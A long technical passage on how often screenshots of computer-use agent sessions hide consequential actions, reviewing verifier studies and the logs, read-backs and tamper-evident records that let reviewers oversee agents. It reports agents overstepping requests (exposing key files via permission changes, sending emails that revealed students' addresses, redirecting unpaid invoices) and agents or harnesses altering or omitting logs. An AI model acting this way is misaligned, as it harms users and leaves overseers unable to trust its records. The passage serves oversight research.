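If the logs contained 200 consequential steps and a careful reader couldn't establish 30 of them from the screenshots, $h$ would be 15%.

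No published study appears to have measured $h$. The nearest result for individual steps comes from work on recovering key commands from pairs of screenshots, but it concerns which keys someone pressed, not what the keys did. Most of the other evidence comes from research on verifiers, programs that decide whether an agent completed its task or behaved safely. These studies count errors over whole runs, and a verifier can misjudge a run even if the screenshots show everything it needs.

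Let $m$ be the share of failed runs whose failure left no sign in the screenshots. If a judge passes those runs with probability $g_h$ and visibly failed runs with probability $g_v$, the share of failed runs it passes is

$$f = m\,g_h + (1-m)\,g_v$$

We can't work out $m$, the share of failed runs whose failure the screenshots hide, from a judge's error rate alone. For example, a judge might pass 28% of failed runs. If it passes every hidden failure and no visible one, $m$ is 28%. If it passes 60% of hidden failures and 20% of visible ones, $m$ is 20%. If it passes both kinds equally often, $m$ could be anything.

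### Checking the machine as well as the last screenshot

*VeriCUA*, an October 2026 paper from Google and the University of Hong Kong, compares a judge that relies on screenshots with a verifier that can also inspect the machine. The verifier first finds out which apps, folders and databases exist. It then turns the user's request into a list of requirements and picks a check for each, such as reading a file or querying an app's database.

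The verifier's central rule is that an agent's claims can't prove an outcome. If the agent reports that it saved a note, the verifier labels the report "asserted". It gives the same label to a screenshot taken before the agent clicked "Save", because that shows only what the agent was about to do. A file read after the click is "attested", and the verifier marks a requirement as met only on attested evidence. On a live machine, it marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks agree. If some requirements remain unknown and none is unmet, it abstains.

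The table gives each method's false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that the method passed as successes, not a share of all runs or of runs with hidden steps. The "generated checker" is a script that a model writes for each task to inspect the machine once.

| Test | Failed runs | Screenshot judge | Generated checker | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 41 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
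| OSWorld (desktop) | 201 | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 129 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

On OSWorld, the judge passed 56 failed runs and VeriCUA passed 28. The difference of 28, or 14% of failed runs, may overstate how often screenshots hid the failure, because the judge saw only the final screenshot and some of those failures may have been obvious in earlier ones.

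VeriCUA also abstained on 22% of OSWorld runs, and the researchers counted each abstention as a "fail" verdict. A verifier that abstains when unsure will pass fewer failed runs, even if it has no more information than the judge. But abstention probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because VeriCUA passed almost as many successful runs as the judge, 114 compared with 120.

The benchmark's verdicts contain errors too. According to the researchers, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successes that the official evaluator had marked as failures. Correcting those 18 would lower VeriCUA's false-positive rate to about 5% and put the judge's between 21% and 31%, depending on how many of the same runs the judge had passed. The gap would remain after the correction, and may be wider than it is in the table.

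In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The screenshot judge and the generated checker both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. In another run, the agent queued music in the right order, but the judge and the checker both marked the run as failed because only the app's database could confirm the order.

### What the verifier could settle without machine state

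The same research includes two tests that come closer to measuring $h$, because the verifier could say that it didn't know. In the AndroidWorld test, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the graphical interface, and on 82% when it could also read files, databases and settings. With the extra access it recognised 29 of the 33 successful runs, compared with 19 without it. It passed 3 failed runs in both cases.

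So machine state mainly helped to confirm that something had worked, which matters to a reviewer who has to establish whether an agent deleted a file or sent a payment. But 37 percentage points is not an estimate of $h$, for two reasons. The rules favour machine state, since they treat a stored record as stronger evidence than the current screen. And a run with five requirements stays undecided if the verifier establishes four of them but can't settle the fifth.

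The other test used recorded sessions from WebArena, a set of web tasks. With screenshots alone, the verifier settled 33% of runs under its evidence rules. Adding the recorded accessibility trees raised this to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. When the evidence didn't settle a run, the software fell back on an initial judgment from the last few screenshots and the agent's log. Those judgments were evidently right about as often as the ones based on the evidence rules.

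The trees here would help a reviewer a lot, because a reviewer needs more than a good guess before telling an account's owner that the agent changed the account. They wouldn't help a developer who only wants a success rate.

### Unsafe runs that still complete the task

An agent can finish its task but cause harm along the way, and a completion test won't measure that harm. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well verifiers detect such runs. Its main benchmark, AutoElicit-Bench, covers harm that agents cause during ordinary tasks, without malicious instructions from the user.

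The verifier, SCOUT, works in two stages. First, a model with no tools reads the user's request, the first screenshot and the list of actions, and writes down what needs checking. It doesn't see the reasoning of the agent being checked, because that agent's claims about safety may be wrong. A second agent then carries out these checks, using tools to inspect files and settings, operate the interface and retrieve earlier screenshots.

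The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe runs. Every verifier uses GPT-5.6 Terra. Chen and colleagues adapted the other five verifiers from earlier work on task completion and gave all five the same general safety criteria.

| Verifier | Evidence | F1 for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 11.1 |
| DistRL | Last screenshot | 17.6 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots and the list of actions | 69.1 |
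| VAGEN | Screenshots and the live machine | 29.4 |
| IRA | Screenshots and the live machine | 38.9 |
| SCOUT | Screenshots, the list of actions and the live machine | 75.4 |

The increase from 11.1 to 69.1 is strong evidence that the last screenshot alone is a poor record of whether an agent acted safely. If an agent uploads a private file and then returns to the desktop, the last screenshot shows only the desktop. But the increase didn't come only from using the full set of screenshots, because ZeroGUI also received the actions and combined four votes.

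The 6-point difference between ZeroGUI and SCOUT is harder to interpret because they judged different runs. A verifier that uses the live machine may change it, so each verifier with tools judged its own fresh set of runs, while those without tools shared a recorded set. Percentages elsewhere in the paper are consistent with a benchmark of 116 tasks and about 35 unsafe runs. With so few unsafe runs, variation between the sets could easily produce a 6-point difference.

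The labels might understate the benefit of inspecting the machine, because they come from software that summarises and evaluates only the recorded run. If an agent did something harmful that the record didn't show, the label would probably be "safe", and a verifier that found the harm would lose points for it. The benchmark is therefore better for testing whether a verifier recognises recorded harm than for counting harm that the record omits.

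### Changed permissions and an email being sent

Two of SCOUT's cases show what inspection can add. In one, the user asked an agent to set all ordinary files in the current folder and "any related parent directories" to permission mode 644, which lets every user account on the machine read them. The agent did this in the current folder, then moved up to the user's home directory and ran the same command on everything there.

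The screenshots didn't show which files the permission change had affected. SCOUT listed them and found the login keyring and the browser's and email program's key databases, all set to 644, which gives every user read permission. It judged the run unsafe, although the user's request could be read as covering the home directory. But SCOUT checked permissions only after the run, so without an earlier list it couldn't prove which files had been private before.

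In the other case, the user wanted help adding recipients to a payment reminder "so I can send it right away". The agent entered four students' addresses and clicked "Send". SCOUT checked the live interface and found a dialog showing that the message was being sent. All four addresses were in the visible "To" field, so each student could have learned who else owed tuition.

In both cases, the action log already included the crucial command or click, and evidence from the machine added information about its effect. A reviewer with only screenshots would have had less information, but one who also had the action log could have flagged either case. The email example also does not prove delivery, since SCOUT searched the email program's files and still relied on the dialog as evidence of an attempt.

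### More access, but worse judgments

Verifiers with access to the machine often don't do much better than those without it. If missing evidence caused most errors, we would expect a larger difference. On AndroidWorld, the generated checkers had a false-positive rate of 16.9%, compared with 15.4% for the last-screenshot judge. The published precision and recall imply slightly different rates, with the checkers wrongly passing 8 of 41 runs and the judge 6, but the checkers still did no better. Even with access, a script can read the wrong folder or query a database that doesn't contain the answer.

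VAGEN and IRA could both inspect the machine, but they scored far below ZeroGUI, which couldn't. In a related experiment with the same agent model, about 30% of runs were unsafe. At that rate, a verifier that called every run unsafe would have an F1 of 46, higher than VAGEN's or IRA's. Running VAGEN with Claude Sonnet 5 raised its score only to 41.7.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that investigate without first working out the risks specific to the task. In one run, an agent converted a receipt to PDF by uploading it to an outside website. The screenshots showed the upload, but a tool-using verifier didn't recognise it as a privacy problem. When the researchers had SCOUT plan and investigate in one prompt instead of planning in a separate stage, its score fell from 75.4 to 53.1, even though it had the same tools and access to the same evidence.

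The other *VeriCUA*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, also separates the effect of a verifier's access from the effect of its skill. All the verifiers in this table use the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the figures show how often they agreed with the benchmarks' own checks.

| Verifier | OSWorld | MobileWorld (phone apps) | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, recorded screenshots | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
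| Live machine, no special training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Live machine, trained to choose checks | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

Access to the machine added about 2 points or less on the desktop and phone tasks, while training added 8 points on desktop and 4 on phone. On websites, access added 10.5 points over ZeroGUI. But two other judges that saw only recorded screenshots reached 57.8% there, so access added only about 4 points over the best of them.

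One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation, so a single slide without notes was enough to show that the task was incomplete. Both GPT-5.4 and the trained verifier could have found such a slide. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides, and the component operating the machine kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained verifier looked for one slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

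Even a capable model that can inspect the live machine makes mistakes when judging whether a task was completed. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that file changes, settings and background processes can be hard even for people to judge from the screen. They introduced VAGEN, whose verifier had a success rate of 83.1% on OSWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and access to the live machine. Given that access, missing screenshots can't explain all of the remaining 17%.

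### Better reading of the same screenshots

A better way of reading screenshots can also remove many errors without access to the machine. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built a "Universal Verifier" for recorded web sessions (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). It writes its criteria from the task alone, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few. A separate pass looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

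They compared it with two existing judges on two sets of sessions that people had labelled. The table gives false-positive rates.

| Judge | Model | 140 sessions, in-house labels | 106 sessions, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% |

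Replacing WebVoyager's original judge with the Universal Verifier cut the false positive rate from 45% to 1% in one set and from 60% to 8% in the other. Most of the original judge's false positives were therefore avoidable without inspecting the machine. The evidence differed slightly, because WebVoyager's judge didn't receive the full list of actions. WebJudge did receive it, but still had more false positives than the Universal Verifier when both used GPT-5.2.

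Rosset and colleagues credit their design rather than the newer model, which seems too strong for false positives. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 produced 35 of the 44 points of improvement on the in-house set. But the switch also raised the share of real successes that judge rejected from 24% to 44%, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier.

Google's *VeriCUA* reports a similar comparison on 284 difficult recordings, in which judges that saw the last five frames were right 57.0% of the time using Gemini 3 Flash and 69.7% using Claude Opus 4.8. In one recording, the agent chose a park although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one, and two of three judges passed the run. In another, the preview showed text at the top of an image instead of in the centre, and all three judges passed it. The screenshots in both recordings contained the evidence, but the judges that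 passed these runs missed it or failed to use it.

Human reviewers also miss problems. When Rosset and colleagues showed outside reviewers the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a problem. A test of $h$ in which one person looks through the screenshots once would therefore count many visible steps as hidden.

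The low error rates don't mean that the screenshots contained everything, either. Reviewers based their labels on the same recorded sessions and didn't check what the websites had stored. A false "Saved" message could mislead both the reviewer and the verifier, and the test would count their agreement as a correct result.

### Errors in the benchmark's own answers

Checking the machine doesn't guarantee a correct answer to compare screenshots with. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 attempted the same 165 web tasks in four settings, and reviewers examined the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failures. In each setting, they found that 9 to 14 of these runs had succeeded, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

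Altogether, they corrected 47 of 468 failure labels, or about 10%. The evaluator had rejected some correct answers because of their format and had missed some successful changes on the websites. If a screenshot judge had correctly passed one of these runs, a comparison with the original labels would have counted it as a false positive.

Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs that the evaluator had passed, so the audit can't show how often the evaluator missed a failure. Those runs would be especially useful for estimating $h$, because an agent can pass the final check and still change something else.

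The audit's reviewers relied first on the state of the environment and task-specific records, then on screenshots from before and after each action. The agent's memory came last and could never override what the reviewers saw in the environment. A study of $h$ should use a similar order to decide what happened, but keep that finding separate from what the screenshots alone can prove.

### A study that would measure the share directly

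Such a study would need software whose databases the researchers control. On a live shop, they could record what the browser sent, but usually not what the shop stored. Test copies of a shop, an email service, a file-sharing site and an office suite would let agents buy things, send messages, change permissions and edit files. The harness should use ordinary settings for its waits, batches and image sizes, because other settings would change $h$.

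For each session, the researchers would save the normal screenshots and, separately, a complete set of logs. ClawBench's synchronized recordings are a good model for recording browser activity. The study would also need copies of the files and databases from before and after the run to identify which permissions the agent changed. Another check a day later would catch queued changes and delayed rejections.

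The logs would need careful interpretation. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing agents while their environment changes, distinguishes between a server returning information and the agent being shown it. Even a record that an image reached the agent doesn't prove that the agent paid attention to it. To measure $h$, the researchers would need evidence of what changed, but not of what the agent noticed.

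Two people would independently list the consequential steps from the logs, without looking at the screenshots, including steps the user hadn't asked for and changes that failed after a confirmation. A group of users should rate the borderline cases, such as accepting cookies.

False entries in this list would be a serious problem, because screenshots can't establish something that never happened. Suppose the true $h$ is 5%, but 2% of the listed steps are mistakes. The measured share would be

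$$0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 1 = 6.9\%$$

Other reviewers would then receive only the user's request and the screenshots. They would first write down every consequential step they could find. Then they would get a list of real steps mixed with plausible false ones, which would help detect guessing. For example, the list might include "The agent sent the email" for a session that ended with a draft. They would mark each step "happened", "didn't happen" or "can't tell", and identify the screenshots that supported their answer.

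A panel with access to everything would sort the real steps into three groups:

| Result | Example | Counts towards $h$? |
|---|---|---|
| Established | A later screenshot shows the folder without the deleted file, and a reviewer notices | No |
| Visible but missed | An extra recipient is legible in one of 80 screenshots, and nobody notices | No |
| Hidden | The agent turns on a privacy setting, and no screenshot shows whether the site stored it | Yes |

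In doubtful cases, the panel could test whether the screenshots show if a change went through. The researchers would copy the machine and the test server just before the step, then let the change go through in one copy and block it in the other. If both copies produced the same screenshots, no reader could tell from them what had happened. Rerunning the whole task would be a weaker test because, as *VeriCUA* points out, repeating an agent's actions may not reproduce the same final state.

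The researchers could also measure how much an action log helps by giving it to some reviewers along with the screenshots. All groups should review the same sessions, which wasn't possible in SCOUT's comparison. Cui and colleagues' verifier checks the last screenshot first, then earlier ones, and inspects the machine only if it is still uncertain. The study could record which stage settled each step, but it should inspect the machine every time. Otherwise, a verifier that accepted a false "Saved" message would stop before finding the error.

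The study wouldn't have to be very large. If $h$ is about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points would require roughly 384 independent steps. But steps in the same session are likely to be hidden for similar reasons, so more are needed. With five steps per session and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by a factor of $1 + (5-1) \times 0.2 = 1.8$, to about 690 steps from 138 sessions.

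A single figure for how often screenshots hide a consequential step would depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since an order number is easier to see than a changed file permission. Separate estimates of the same precision for purchases, messages, permissions and files would take about 550 sessions, if screenshots hid a similar share of each type and each session focused on one type.

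## Which additional logs close which gap

A log that closes one gap in a screenshot record often doesn't help with another. For example, a network log can't show which window received the agent's typing. The table lists the minimum logging needed to close each gap. A read-back, in the last row, is a new query made after an action to check what a file, database or service contains.

| What the screenshots miss | Least logging needed | What it proves | What it leaves open |
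|---|---|---|---|
| A brief notice | Screen recording at several frames per second | The notice appeared, with this wording | Whether the notice was true |
| Actions in a batch or script | Time-stamped action log, with an entry for each input | Which inputs the harness sent, and in what order | What received them |
| A click on a screen that has changed | The element and window under the pointer when the click arrives | What the agent clicked | What the program did next |
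| Keys sent to the wrong place | The focused window and field at each input, and the field's contents afterwards | Where the text went and what arrived | Whether the program saved it |
| Copying and pasting | The formats and a fingerprint of the clipboard at each copy and paste | Whether the agent pasted the item it had copied | What the receiving program kept |
| A file that the agent saved, moved or deleted | File-system changes | Which file changed, and when | Who or what changed it |
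| Content off the screen | DOM or accessibility snapshot just before the agent submits | What the form contained, including boxes below the viewport | Whether the agent read it |
| Data sent in the background | Network log | What the browser sent and how the server replied | What the server stored |
| A false confirmation | Read-back, or the service's own audit record | What the service held at that time | Whether a later change reversed it |

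A fingerprint here means a hash, which is a short code computed from the content and changes if the content does. It lets a reviewer check whether two clipboard items match without storing either.

A DOM snapshot saved as HTML often contains the original values of the page's form fields, not the current ones. If the agent unticked a box for cancellation insurance, the HTML may still show it as ticked, so the harness has to separately save the current field values and which boxes are ticked.

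### Logging input from inside the page

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built LiteAgent, a research tool that adds a short script to every page the agent opens. When the agent clicks, scrolls or presses a key, the script records the type of action, any text entered, the element's ID and position in the DOM, the page's address, and the time since the last action. LiteAgent also saves a video of the session.

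The harness can log only the input it sent, while LiteAgent's script logs what the page received. Comparing the two logs can reveal input that didn't reach the intended page. If the agent typed interview notes into a chat window by mistake, the text would appear in the harness's log but not in the log of the notes page.

A script inside a page can't detect clicks on the browser's own dialogs or in other programs. It may also miss text that software puts into a field without key presses. Ersoy and colleagues built their own test websites, where every interactive element has a permanent ID. Many ordinary websites don't have these IDs, and an element's position in the DOM can change when the page updates, so it's worth logging the element's visible label too.

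### A shared clock and a step identifier

A reviewer who combines several logs has to know which entries belong to the same step. The simplest way to show this is for the harness to number each step and write that number into every log it controls. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness with three levels. A session covers the agent's use of one environment, a round covers one request from the user, and a step covers one decision by the model and the actions that follow. Since a step can contain several actions, each action also needs its own number.

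A website's server log won't normally include these numbers, so the reviewer has to match its entries by time or by something both logs contain, such as an order number.

Matching by time can mislead if the clocks disagree. Suppose the action log has a click on "Delete" at 14:02:10.4, and the server's log has the deletion at 14:02:10.1. It looks as if someone else deleted the file first, but the server's clock may just be slow. The harness can check by sending a request at time $t_1$, receiving the reply at $t_2$ and reading the server's timestamp $t_s$ from it. The server's clock is ahead of the harness's by about

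$$\theta \approx t_s - \frac{t_1 + t_2}{2}$$

with an error of at most half the round trip, $(t_2 - t_1)/2$. If the request leaves at 10.0 seconds, the reply arrives at 10.4 and the server's timestamp is 9.7, then $\theta$ is $-0.5 \pm 0.2$. The server's clock is 0.3 to 0.7 seconds slow, so the deletion happened between 10.4 and 10.8 seconds, which fits the agent's click. Many websites give the time only in whole seconds, which makes the estimate less precise.

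Even with perfect clocks, events that are close in time may be unrelated. A page can send an autosave request two seconds after the typing that caused it, when the agent has already started its next step. Browsers can record which script or page started each request, which is better evidence of the cause than timing alone.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of logs from three systems. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and a person must first approve the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. For one email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three logs, so a reviewer can conclude that someone approved this email before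 it went out.

For another email, the agent's log has no identifier, and the server's log for that hour was lost. Zhao calls this email undecidable rather than a violation, because someone may have approved it. That seems right, and it's a good reason to log the identifier every time.

### One session with every log

Suppose a user gives an agent a supplier's new bank account number. The agent has to enter it in a spreadsheet, copy it into an accounting website and save it there. The website displays only the last four digits.

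| What the screenshots show | Question left open | Log | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new number in the spreadsheet | Did the agent try to save the file? | Action log | Yes, it pressed Ctrl+S at 14:00:03 |
| The same image | Did the save work? | File-system changes, and a copy of the file | Yes, the file contains the new number |
| A form with dots and the digits 4417 | Is this the whole number from the spreadsheet? | Clipboard log and the field's contents | Yes, the fingerprints match |
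| The top half of the form | What else did the agent submit? | DOM snapshot before the click | A ticked box, "Use for unpaid invoices" |
| The form, 4 seconds before the click | Which button did the agent click? | Element and window log | "Save changes" |
| "Saved" | Had the server made the change yet? | Network log | Not necessarily, because the reply's status was 202, which means accepted for processing |
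| "Saved" | Did the server make the change in the end? | Read-back at 14:05 | Yes, the account has the new number |
| Nothing | What happened to the unpaid invoices? | The website's audit record | At 14:03 it redirected three of them to the new account |

The agent updated an account number, but it also changed where three payments will go, which the user hadn't asked for. A reviewer with only the screenshots would report only the account number update. The DOM snapshot shows that the agent submitted the form with the box ticked, and the audit record shows the resulting change to the payments.

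The other logs are less striking, but if the payment later went to the wrong account, they would rule out a bad paste or an unsaved spreadsheet as the cause.

### What current services record

Developers don't have to build all of this themselves, because several companies run browsers for agents and record what happens in them. The table is based on AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* guide to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Cloudflare's *Session recording* and Browserbase's documentation. It also includes OpenHands, an agent toolkit whose recording feature is described in *Browser Session Recording*.

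| Service | When it records | What it records | How long the recording lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | If the developer turns it on | DOM changes, clicks, scrolling, form input, console messages, browser events and network traffic | Until the customer deletes it |
| Cloudflare (beta) | If the developer turns it on at the start | DOM changes, mouse and keyboard events, page navigation and network traffic | 30 days |
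| Browserbase | By default | Video of up to 10 tabs, browser events, console messages and network traffic | Up to 30 days for most projects |
| OpenHands | When the agent starts it | DOM changes, mouse movements, scrolling and other browser events | Until the developer deletes the files |

AWS has the most complete set of browser logs here. Its replay page puts the video, the pages visited, the agent's actions and the network requests on one timeline, so a reviewer can select an action and jump to that moment in the video. The guide is inconsistent about whether the recording uploads during the session or when it ends. Developers should test this, because the timing determines how much of the recording survives a crash.

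Cloudflare doesn't record video. It uses rrweb, an open-source tool that saves the page's DOM and each later change, then rebuilds the page from them. This can recover a notice that appeared for half a second, or a paragraph below the viewport. But Cloudflare lists several limits:

- It masks the contents of all input fields by default.
- Anything drawn on a canvas, an area that scripts paint directly, appears as a blank space.
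- Frames that load content from another site are missing.
- It doesn't capture WebGL graphics, or what plays in a video or audio element.
- Each tab has its own recording.

Some of these limits affect the most important steps. Shops often put the card form in a frame from their payment company, so the replay of a purchase may have a blank area where the agent entered the card details. Some online document editors draw their text on a canvas, so the replay could show the toolbar and an empty page. If the agent copies a price from one tab to another, the reviewer has to line up two recordings.

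Masking could also give developers a false sense of security. A password hidden in the replay may still be readable in Cloudflare's network recording, which can include the data in each request.

OpenHands gives the agent one tool to start recording and another to stop, and saves the files when recording stops. In its example, the prompt specifies when to use each tool. This is fine for a demonstration, but an agent might fail to start recording, or a malicious web page might cause it to stop. If other people will rely on the record, the developer should have the harness start and stop the recording.

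None of these services lists the clipboard as something it records. Their recordings cover only the browser, so they wouldn't show what a desktop program saved or what a website's server stored.

### Reading back what was stored

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* distinguishes three findings about a PDF export: the agent issued the export command, a file exists, and its contents match the source. A screenshot might show the command, and a file-system log would show that the file exists, but someone has to open the file to check its contents.

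An operation can finish normally with the wrong setting. In one recorded NorthCUA run, the agent had to simulate an electronic circuit at an input of 0.5 volts. It edited the value but didn't commit the edit, so the first simulation ran without an error at the old setting of 0 volts. The agent then entered 0.5 volts again, pressed Enter and repeated the analysis.

NorthCUA checks the agent's work with a separate evaluator, which can look up any recorded step, including saved DOM and accessibility snapshots. It can also inspect the original machine, which the harness keeps running until the required checks finish. The evaluator uses read-only checks where possible. Its command-line tool accepts only approved read-only commands, and any check that could alter the machine needs explicit permission.

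The harness also saves evidence of the final state before the evaluator begins, and logs the evaluator's actions separately. Otherwise, the evaluator might save a file while inspecting it, and the agent would get credit for the save. If a check can't run or the evidence conflicts, the evaluator leaves the question unresolved. A developer who adds read-backs to an ordinary harness could copy most of these rules.

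### When to query

A single read-back shows what the service holds at one moment. It doesn't show whether the agent changed anything, because the value may have been there already. Three readings are much more informative:

| Before the action | Just after | A day later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | New value | New value | The change went through and lasted |
| Old value | New value | Old value | Someone undid the change, or the service later rejected it |
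| Old value | Old value | New value | The change was in a queue, or someone else made it later |
| Old value | Old value | Old value | The change failed, or someone reversed it between readings |
| New value | New value | New value | The value was already correct, and the agent may have changed nothing |

A day is only an example, since a calendar entry may be final within seconds, while a bank transfer can fail days later. The last reading should come after the service would normally have rejected or cancelled the change.

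The query also has to work. The NorthCUA report gives an illustrative example in which a page displays a record's new title after the agent saves it, but the old title returns when the page reloads. This points to a fault in the website only if the save and the reload both finished. If the agent missed the "Save" button, the website should show the old title.

Querying the service through an API is usually better than looking at the page again, because the page may come from the browser's cache. The query should use a read-only account. Even then, reading can have side effects, such as marking an email as read.

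An undo can hide a harmful change. Suppose an agent makes a folder public at 10:00 and private again at 10:04. A query at 10:05 shows that the folder is private, but anyone with the link could have downloaded the files during those four minutes. Some services give each record a version number that rises with every change. If the number went from 7 to 9, the reviewer would know that the folder's record had changed, but not what the changes were.

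### When only the service's own log will do

The folder example needs the service's log, which could show both permission changes and any downloads. That log is also needed for other actions that leave nothing to query afterwards, such as viewing a confidential file. A copy in the "Sent" folder shows that the email program marked a message as sent, but only a mail server's log can show whether another server accepted it.

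The service's log can also show who made a change, if the agent and the user have different accounts. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway's log shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual software, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email, which would often settle the question. Giving the agent its own account would also help.

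For one of Zhao's emails, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, but the authorization server's log has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy, regardless of what the user clicked in the chat. A screenshot of the confirmation would be misleading because it looks like an approval.

Many developers can't get these logs. A company can usually export them from its own email or file-sharing system, but an online shop is unlikely to give a customer its internal records. When developers can't get the logs, read-back is the best available evidence.

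### Passwords and private data

More logging means more private data to protect. An action log may contain passwords, a network log may contain the cookies that keep a user logged in, and a clipboard log may contain anything the user copied during the session. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working as designed can still harm privacy if it reads or keeps more than the task requires.

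This is a serious objection, but a developer can avoid much of the risk by logging less content. The log can identify which stored password the harness used rather than record the password itself, and it can store a fingerprint of the clipboard contents instead of the contents. But an ordinary fingerprint doesn't protect short secrets. A six-digit login code has only a million possible values, so anyone who obtains its fingerprint can compute the fingerprint of every possible code and find the match almost instantly. The harness should therefore use a secret key to make the fingerprint, and store the key separately from the log.

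Browserbase lets developers turn off logging and recording for sessions that involve passwords. This protects the password, but it also leaves no log or recording of anything else in the session, which might include a payment that someone later needs to check. It would be more useful to mask the password and keep the time, the field and the website.

Old logs are also a risk because they can contain private content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, encrypts this content and later removes it without deleting the log entry. A reviewer can still see that the agent took an action and whether the system allowed it. Zhao similarly recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle the question and limiting who can read them and for how long.

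### Storage

The amount of storage needed depends heavily on the type of log. Suppose a ten-minute session has 150 actions, with a 300-kilobyte screenshot after each. The screenshots take 45 megabytes, while an action log with 500 bytes per entry takes 75 kilobytes. Adding the element, window and focus to each entry might triple the log's size, to 0.5% of that of the screenshots.

Storage is a reasonable objection to recording everything all the time, but a weak one to keeping an action log, which can be much smaller than video or network logs. Most of a network log's size usually comes from responses such as images and scripts, so a developer could keep every request but save the full response only when the request might change something. DOM recordings are small on pages that change little, but Cloudflare warns that pages with live data or heavy animation can produce many events.

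### Logs the agent could alter

An agent with access to the command line might be able to edit or delete logs on its own machine. A design fault in the harness can also leave things out of the logs.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One of them, the coding tool SWE-agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

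A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ computes the fingerprint and $\|$ joins the two pieces. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an edit is easy to detect. But the chain doesn't show whether the entries were true or complete when written. When Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out a reply or invent a sentence as it wrote its log, the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

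Someone who controls the log can also replace the entire chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, proposes signing the latest fingerprint at intervals or storing it with a separate trusted service. With longer intervals, more recent history could disappear without immediate detection, so high-risk systems might sign or store the fingerprint after every privileged action. Either method protects existing entries but can't recover an event that the harness never logged.

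Zhao shows why checking the agent's log alone cannot solve this. A log that lists two approved emails would look the same if the agent had also sent a third, unapproved email and left it out, and a signature on the log would still be valid. A single unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email, but proving the claim requires a record that would include any unapproved email.

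The solution is a second log that neither the agent nor its harness writes. Dai and colleagues logged the harness's exchanges with the model and its actions on the environment from outside the harness, then compared this log with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the outside log had been left out of the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

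Dai and colleagues showed that a second log can work, but they tested coding agents and made the alterations themselves, so their results don't show how often a computer-use agent's log is wrong. For a computer-use agent, the second log could come from a network proxy on another machine, the company that runs the remote browser, or the website itself.

How independent the second log has to be depends on whom the reviewer distrusts. A developer checking their own agent can store the log where the agent has no access. AWS's sample settings let the recorder read and write files in the customer's storage but not delete them. The recorder can still overwrite a file, though, unless the developer keeps old versions or locks the files.

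An outside auditor may also distrust the developer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs the log. The auditor would need fingerprints or records held by someone else. The law may not require this. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Article 12 of the EU AI Act mandates automatic event recording for high-risk systems but no cryptographic protection.

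### Logs that nobody reads

A reviewer who already has 150 screenshots may not want to read hundreds of network requests too. Extra logs may not help much if people or models simply read them. When Dai and colleagues gave language models the outside log together with the harness's record, the models' rate of identifying the fault in the code barely changed, and one model's rate fell by 6 points in one set of runs.

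Readers were also poor at noticing altered records. Three people from a group of twenty read each record, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones.

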